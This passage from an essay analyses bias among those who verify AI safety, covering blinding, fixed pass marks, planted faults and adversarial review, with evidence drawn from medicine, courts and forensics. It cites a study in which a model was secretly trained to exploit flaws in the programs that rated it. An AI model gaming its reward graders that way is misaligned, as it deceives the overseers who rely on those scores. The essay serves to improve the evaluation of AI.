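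Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program and discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did discover it. Across the five models, the single agents' advantage on the sepsis task averaged 24 points, but it fell to about 4 once the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs. These factors explained the results less well on the news task.

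Adding verifiers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues added reviewers and told them to consider the safety of the whole system and reject unsafe work, but the gap remained. The most reliable solution was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished system, with authority to change anyone's code. This suggests that a team of verifying agents also needs one agent responsible for the overall verdict, though the experiment tested teams that built systems rather than teams that assessed them.

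The study also used an algorithmic verifier, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the transcripts and recorded whether the agents had tested the program, found harm or tried to fix it. It had to quote evidence for each positive finding, but it was also shown how well each program had performed. Like a fingerprint examiner who has heard about a confession, it may have looked harder for good behaviour in runs that ended well. That bias would exaggerate how much of the gap the behaviour explains. The researchers could check for it by having people who don't know the results read a sample of the transcripts.

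### What programs do better than people

Programs have advantages as verifiers. They can grade far more material than people can, as the medical study's 13,760 sets of judgements show, and they don't get tired. Researchers can also rerun a program under slightly different conditions without worrying that it remembers the previous attempt, whereas the fingerprint studies had to rely on experts not recognising their own old cases.

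The swap test is much easier to apply when the verifier is an algorithm. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of answers with invented labels, then exchanged the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o was 30 percentage points more likely to choose an answer when it was labelled as new than when it was dated 1950, but it never mentioned the date in its written reasons. Reading a grader's explanations is therefore a poor substitute for testing it, at least for these models, which are now old.

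Swapping the order of the answers can reveal just as much. In the panel that Awuni and colleagues studied, the graders changed their choice in 55 per cent of cases when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order. Evaluators can run both orders and treat contradictory results as ties, though this discards any real preference the grader had. But a grader that passes these tests may still be biased. In the medical study, revealing the authors' names hardly changed the rankings, so swapping the names would probably have missed most of the self-preference.

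A stable bias is also easier to correct than an erratic one. Suppose a grader flags a share $s$ of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest ones. If it flags a share $q$ of all transcripts, the true rate of deception is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

With $s = 0.80$, $f = 0.05$ and $q = 0.11$, the true rate is 8 per cent. But if the grader catches only 60 per cent of deception by a closely related model, the same $q$ gives a true rate of about 11 per cent. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating each combination of grader and model against known answers. For deception, that requires transcripts that people have labelled reliably, which are much harder to get than answers to exam questions.

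The expert panel that Barrett and colleagues simulated with GPT-4o-mini shows the limits of repeatability. It gave nearly the same answer, around 66 per cent, on every run. Outsiders can also read every simulated expert's reasoning, which is rarely possible with a human panel.

But rerunning the panel measures only how much its estimates vary. If the right answer were 90 per cent, a thousand more runs would not reveal it. Someone could test for partiality by changing the developer's name in the safety case, or by replacing GPT-4o-mini with another company's model, and seeing whether the estimate changes. Testing the panel's accuracy would require comparing its forecasts with what later happened.

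## Which biases can be constrained and which cannot

Showing that a panel of verifiers favours the developer is useful only if someone can do something about the bias. Haugen thinks the chance of doing so depends on where the bias comes from. His one-sentence argument has three premises.

1. Cognitive biases are part of being human, and nobody can erase them from the brain.
2. Societal biases come from outside pressures, such as money or management, which other people may be able to see.
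3. People can more readily constrain a bias that they can see.

If so, societal biases should be easier to constrain than cognitive ones.

There is good evidence for the first premise. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Cognitive and Social Biases in Judicial Decision-Making* (2021) describes a study of US administrative law judges in which about 97 per cent put themselves in the top half of their colleagues at avoiding bias. But Haugen compares *erasing* one kind of bias with *constraining* the other. Constraining a bias means reducing its effect on the verdict, which may be possible even if the bias remains. Haugen also assumes, in the third premise, that someone who sees a bias will be willing and able to act.

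### Removing, blocking, balancing and disclosing

The Australian Law Reform Commission describes another experiment, in which judges decided how much to award in damages. Half of them learned that the plaintiff had seen a similar case on television, in which the award was $415,300. Their median award was $50,000, compared with $6,250 among the judges who heard nothing about the television case.

There are four ways to deal with a bias like this. *Removing* it would mean training judges until the television figure no longer affected them. *Blocking* it means keeping the figure from them, which worked completely for the judges who never heard it, although they were presumably as suggestible as the others. *Balancing* it would mean also mentioning a very low award and hoping the two effects cancelled out. *Disclosing* it would mean telling the parties what the judge had heard and leaving them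 to guess how much it mattered.

The psychologist Tom Stafford similarly distinguishes between removing a bias, insulating people against its triggers, and mitigating its effects. He considers mitigation the easiest but insufficient on its own. He also thinks such measures last only if institutions adopt them, because individuals often lack the perspective or resources to fight bias alone. Haugen recommends minimising biases or at least balancing them, and doesn't discuss hiding information from the verifier.

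### Training and considering the opposite

Training can weaken a cognitive bias, but most of the bias remained in the two studies described here. In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported that training games with personal feedback reduced each of six biases by at least 32 per cent immediately afterwards, and by at least 24 per cent two months later. In another study, cited by the Australian Law Reform Commission, the bias blind spot fell by up to 39 per cent.

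It is less clear whether training helps people in their work. Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues (2019) gave 290 graduate students a business case based on the Challenger launch, without telling them it had anything to do with their training. Students who had already been trained were less likely to choose the inferior option that fitted their initial hypothesis. But training made little difference when Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested it on a task much more like reading a safety case. They planted nine major errors in each paper they sent to a medical journal's reviewers, who found fewer than three on average.

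A specific instruction seems to work better than a general appeal to be fair. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked people with strong views on the death penalty to judge studies of whether it deters murder. Telling them to be objective did not help, but their bias fell greatly when they were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

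Verifiers of AI can also ask themselves whether they would have given a study the same grade if its result had been reversed. If the grader is an AI, the evaluator can test this directly by giving it the same study with the result reversed, in a fresh session, and comparing the two grades.

Retraining a program may also remove its bias in a way that isn't possible with a person. *aipsy-judge* (2026) describes a model that grades how chatbots affect users' psychological safety. Its developers corrected it against a psychologist's judgements instead of an average of commercial models' judgements. This may well remove a preference for one company's style, but the model can then pick up the psychologist's biases. Using more psychologists would reduce that risk unless they all shared the same training.

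### Blinding

Blinding keeps an assessor from learning something that might influence their judgement. In medical trials, this is usually which treatment each patient received. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), by Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues, compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials. When the outcome required judgement, unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36 per cent on average.

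The assessors did this by misclassifying a median of only 3 per cent of patients per trial. Suppose 100 of a trial's 200 patients receive a new treatment, and 20 of those 100 remain ill. An assessor who hopes that the treatment works records 6 of the 20 as recovered. Those 6 are 3 per cent of all the patients, but the treated group's recorded odds of remaining ill fall from 20/80 to 14/86, a drop of 35 per cent. A human or AI grader who is lenient about a few borderline transcripts could distort a comparison between two models just as much.

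Later research mostly agrees about subjective outcomes. Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues, in *Empirical Evidence of Observer Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, analysed 66 trials with 9,451 patients and found that unblinded assessors exaggerated effects by 29 per cent on average, and by more in trials funded by industry. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* found an exaggeration of 68 per cent on subjective scales, although the confidence interval ran from 14 to 230 per cent.

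Some studies find little or no effect. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports almost no difference when researchers combined objective and subjective outcomes, which is easy to explain because an assessor has little room to misjudge whether a patient died. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found no difference across 858 trials, even for subjective outcomes, which is harder to explain. Perhaps assessors care less about the answer when they are recording side effects. The study also compared different trials, which is a weaker method than comparing two assessors within one trial. *The impact of blinding on trial results* also rates the within-trial evidence as more reliable.

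Blinding is therefore most valuable where grading depends on judgement, as it does with deception. It also protects against financial pressure, because graders can't favour a client if they don't know which transcripts are the client's.

However, graders may recognise the model from its writing. In 2025, Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a program to tell which of five well-known chatbots had written a text, and it was right 97 per cent of the time. The clues remained when another model rewrote or translated the text. Human graders are probably worse at this, but many use these chatbots every day.

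If graders recognise a share $q$ of the transcripts, and knowing the author shifts their result by $b$, the remaining bias is about

$$q \times b.$$

Suppose graders would flag 50 of every 100 ambiguous transcripts, but only 45 if they know that a client's model wrote them. If the name is hidden but they still recognise the model in 80 per cent of the transcripts, they would flag 46. Rewriting the transcripts more heavily might make the model harder to recognise, but it could also destroy evidence of deception.

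Evaluators can hide whether a transcript comes from before or after a safety fix, and graders may not be able to tell, because two versions of one model write in much the same way. Evaluators can also hide earlier test results and the developer's own conclusion. None of this is possible for the final verdict on a frontier model, because whoever decides on its release has to know which model it is.

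Blinding also has to happen before anyone grades the evidence. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, no analysis can reliably correct results biased by a lack of blinding. Yet many researchers don't use it. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, reviewed trials from four leading medical journals. In 125 of them, someone had to assess the outcome, and some of the people involved knew who was getting which treatment. Few of these trials reported blinded assessment.

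### Revealing information in a fixed order

Verifiers sometimes need information that could bias them, so it can't be withheld permanently. For these cases, Itiel Dror, who led the fingerprint experiments, and his colleagues proposed linear sequential unmasking. Examiners study the mark from the crime scene and record what they see before they look at the suspect's print. They may revise their notes afterwards only within limits, and the original notes stay on file.

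There is good evidence for the problem this procedure addresses. In 2015, Bradford Ulery and colleagues had 170 fingerprint examiners mark the features of a crime-scene print before and after seeing the print they had to compare it with. In 90 per cent of the cases where examiners declared a match, they had added or deleted features after seeing the second print. Some changes may have been honest corrections, since a second print can draw attention to a real detail. But without the first set of markings, nobody could have known how often examiners revised them. There is weaker evidence that the procedure makes the final decisions more accurate.

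The procedure suits AI assessment well. A grader could first score a transcript without knowing the model's earlier results, then read the instructions the model was given and score the transcript again. The order matters a lot with human graders, because they can't forget what they have read. An AI grader can start each stage in a fresh session, so evaluators can compare several orders. If they do, they have to decide which order to report before they see the scores.

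Early decisions can also bias later ones. The Australian Law Reform Commission cites a study of Swedish judges, who were most likely to convict defendants they had themselves ordered detained before trial. One remedy is to have different judges make the two decisions. A developer could likewise have one team decide whether a model is safe enough for internal use and another decide whether to release it publicly. The second team would lose some of what the first had learned, unless it received the first team's evidence without its verdict.

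### Fixing the analysis in advance

Researchers can also commit to an analysis before they know what it will show. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the result. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis tested was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but only 44 per cent of the registered reports.

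Bias in the ordinary papers probably doesn't explain all of this difference, because researchers chose the format themselves and may have used registered reports for riskier hypotheses. But psychologists writing ordinary papers are unlikely to have been right 96 per cent of the time, so selective analysis or publication probably accounts for much of the gap.

Evaluators can choose the prompts, the number of attempts, the grader and the pass mark before testing begins, as Anthropic could have done for its staff survey. They can't plan every test, because they need to follow up on unexpected results, but they can report the follow-up tests separately.

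The promise to publish is as important as the plan. A developer that agrees to publication before testing starts can't withdraw its consent because it dislikes the result. This blocks the financial pressure to withhold bad results, whereas fixing the pass mark in advance mainly blocks confirmation bias. The developer would still need an exception for security flaws, and someone else should decide when it applies.

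### Several teams and planted faults

Even a careful analysis depends on choices that other researchers might make differently. In 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked them whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, a slight effect in the opposite direction, to 2.93.

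Some of this variation can follow the analysts' opinions. George Borjas and Nate Breznau examined a similar experiment in which 71 teams studied whether immigration reduces support for welfare programmes. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects than teams that opposed it. Averaging their results would cancel out their biases only if the two sides were equally represented and equally biased. Publishing the whole range is more informative because readers can see how much the results depend on the analyst.

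For AI, the easiest version would be to give several teams the same transcripts, which requires no access to the developer's systems. Evaluators could also run hundreds of AI analysts on them, but analysts based on similar models are likely to share mistakes. *aipsy-judge* argues that an average of several companies' graders is as likely to miss rare dangers as the worst grader. That is too strong, since the other graders still pull the average down. But if three graders give a dangerous answer safety scores of 10, 4 and 4, the average is 6, and the answer passes if the pass mark is 5. Using the lowest score would catch it but would also produce more false alarms.

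Planting a fault in a model tests its verifiers directly. For the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, researchers at Anthropic secretly trained a model to seek high scores from the programs that rated its answers, including by exploiting flaws in those programs. They then asked four teams to find the fault. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

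Planted faults can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. If testers find 15 of 20 planted faults, and 30 real ones along the way, they have probably found about three quarters of the real faults as well. The estimated total is

$$\frac{30}{15/20} = 40,$$

which leaves about 10 undiscovered. The estimate is too low if real faults are harder to find than planted ones, which is likely, because people can only plant faults they have thought of.

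Verifiers may also miss a fault because they lack skill or time, so a low score is not evidence of bias. To test for bias, someone could plant the same fault in the client's model and a rival's, then compare how often verifiers report it in each. Both developers would have to cooperate, but the method itself could be tested on open models.

### A developer and a hostile challenger

Another approach is to accept that the developer's safety team will be biased and give it an opponent. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the developer make the strongest case it can for safety while challengers look for flaws. They expect the two sides' biases to "cancel each other out", or at least substantially correct each other, as opposing lawyers' biases do in court.

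In their version, the team writing the safety case includes people from different professions and holds regular sessions to attack its own argument. The developer then appoints critics from elsewhere in the company, and finally brings in outsiders. After each stage, the developer changes the safety case or records the doubts that remain.

The biases would cancel only if they happened to be the same size. Suppose the true probability that a system is safe is 0.70. The developer overstates it by 0.20 and says 0.90, while the challenger understates it by 0.05 and says 0.65. Their average is

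$$\frac{0.90 + 0.65}{2} = 0.775,$$

which is still 0.075 too high. If approval requires 0.75, the system passes when it should fail. Giving the challenger four times as much weight as the developer would produce exactly 0.70, but nobody could choose those weights without already knowing the answer.

Both sides may also have missed the same danger. If the true probability is 0.60 once that danger is included, the average is too high by 0.175, and they could argue for months without discovering the error.

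Barrett and colleagues, however, want the two sides to argue rather than average their numbers, and an argument can produce new evidence. If a hostile challenger finds that nobody ever switched on a monitor, the challenger's motives don't matter, because anyone can check the logs. Adversarial review is therefore a good way to find particular flaws, but not to arrive at an unbiased overall probability.

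Assurance 2.0, a method for writing safety cases, makes the search for flaws in them systematic. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) calls an objection to any part of a case a defeater. The people writing the case must investigate each defeater and then show that it is mistaken, change the argument or the system, or knowingly accept the remaining risk. They also keep a record, so that reviewers can see whether someone has already answered their doubts. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists this kind of examination as a way of assessing confidence, alongside logical soundness, probability and residual risk.

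Bloomfield and Rushby consider the search for defeaters the main protection against confirmation bias, but they present no experiment showing that it makes safety cases less biased. They also warn that assumptions people make without noticing are a significant source of error. An outsider is more likely than a colleague to notice these assumptions, but an outsider with the same training may miss them too.

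Nancy Leveson proposed that certifiers try to show that a system is unsafe. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), by a working group of British safety engineers, objects to relying on this alone because it could replace a positive bias with a negative one. The engineers recommend that safety cases describe both the safe and the unsafe characteristics of a system, and they would count a case as successful even if it shows that the system isn't safe yet. They also suggest that people ask colleagues "Why am I wrong?" instead of "Am I right?". The advice is sensible, but the engineers admit that the literature they draw on offers few reliable ways to reduce bias.

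Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people who really disagreed prompted more original thinking in a group than people assigned to play devil's advocate. If this holds for safety teams, a colleague the developer appoints as critic will be less useful than someone who actually doubts the system.

The courtroom comparison also leaves out the judge. Opposing lawyers don't decide the case, and in many courts the prosecution must share evidence that helps the defence. With frontier AI, the developer usually decides whether to release the system and controls what the challenger can see. For adversarial review to work as a court does, it would need an impartial decision-maker and a rule that gives both sides the same evidence.

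### Whether Haugen's order is the wrong way round

Most of these methods constrain a cognitive bias without removing it. Blinded assessors are no more open-minded than unblinded ones, but they can't favour a treatment if they don't know who received it. Financial pressure, however, can persist openly for decades because the people who could remove it often benefit from it. This suggests that Haugen's order should be reversed.

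*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, discusses some people's fear that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory, could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to the article, every major paper that supported the safety of this collider or of an earlier American one had a compromising tie to a laboratory. The two papers most relevant to the fears of the time had only CERN-affiliated authors. CERN described a 2003 report as the work of "independent scientists", although one of them worked at CERN.

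The ties were publicly known, but that did not constrain them. They don't show that the physicists were wrong, and the collider has since run for years without destroying anything. But the laboratory wanted its collider to run, and it chose its own reviewers on a question that concerned everyone on Earth. Kalkar and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in AI, where outside evaluations typically happen because a frontier company volunteers or pays for them.

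Haugen's side has good evidence too. The Gujarat reforms greatly reduced false reports by changing who chose and paid the auditors. A law can ban a payment, and an inspector can check bank records to see whether it has stopped, but nobody can inspect a verifier's mind that way. Blinding also requires hiding the relevant fact, which is often impossible with a famous model. Medical researchers have neglected blinded assessment even though it is well known, so a bias that people can block may persist for lack of effort.

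The two kinds of bias are also hard to separate. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that writing a safety case at the end of a project increases the pressure to show that the system is safe, which raises the risk of confirmation bias. A management decision about the schedule can therefore make a cognitive bias more likely. *Human and organizational biases affecting the management of safety* (Reiman and Rollenhagen, 2011) similarly warns against treating people as individuals who make bad decisions in a social vacuum. Starting the safety case earlier might improve its writers' judgement more than a course on bias would.

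Haugen also discusses technical bias, which can arise when the developer and the verifier use the same tools. This bias comes from the tools rather than from habits of mind or pressure, and it may be the easiest to remove if a different tool exists.

Haugen is probably right that societal biases are easier for outsiders to prove. Whether anyone constrains a bias depends more on who controls the remedy. An evaluator can hide labels from its graders and fix its pass marks in advance without anyone's permission, but it can't create a public fund or force a developer to accept a critic. Procedures also need managers who want them to work. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this when they discuss the Boeing 737 MAX. They think Boeing ignored established safety requirements and the regulator may have been captured, and they conclude that their methods can't work without a genuine safety culture.

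The table gives a rough judgement for each of the main biases. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, courts and psychology, so the entries for AI assessment are less certain.

| Bias | Removable? | Blockable? | Balanceable? | Only disclosable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | Partly, by training | Largely, by blinding and fixed pass marks | Partly, by a real critic | No |
| Anchoring | Partly, by training | Yes, if the first estimate comes before the old figure | Unreliably | No |
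| Irrelevant context | No | Yes for single transcripts, rarely for a final verdict | Unreliably | No |
| Overconfidence | Partly, by feedback on past verdicts | No | Partly, by a search for defeaters | No |
| Bias blind spot | Partly, by training | No, but outside checks make it matter less | No | No |
| Groupthink | Partly, by changing how leaders run meetings | Partly, if members record their views before discussion | Partly, by outsiders | No |
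| Shared assumptions | Rarely | No | Only by people with different training | Often not even that, because nobody notices them |
| Deadline and management pressure | Yes, but only by managers or law | Partly, by a right to publish agreed in advance | Poorly | No |
| Payment by the developer | Yes, by pooled funding | Partly, by hiding the client from graders | Poorly | No, though verifiers often only disclose it |
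| Hope of a job or future access | Partly, by waiting periods and guaranteed access | Partly, by hiding the client from graders | Poorly | Often |
| Friendships and social ties | No | Partly, by assigning someone else | Poorly | Often, in a small field |
| An AI grader's preference for its own family | Partly, by retraining | Partly, because style reveals the author | Partly, by graders from other families | No |
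| Errors that AI models share | Not by any proven method | No | Only by evidence from a different source | Mostly, once someone has measured them |
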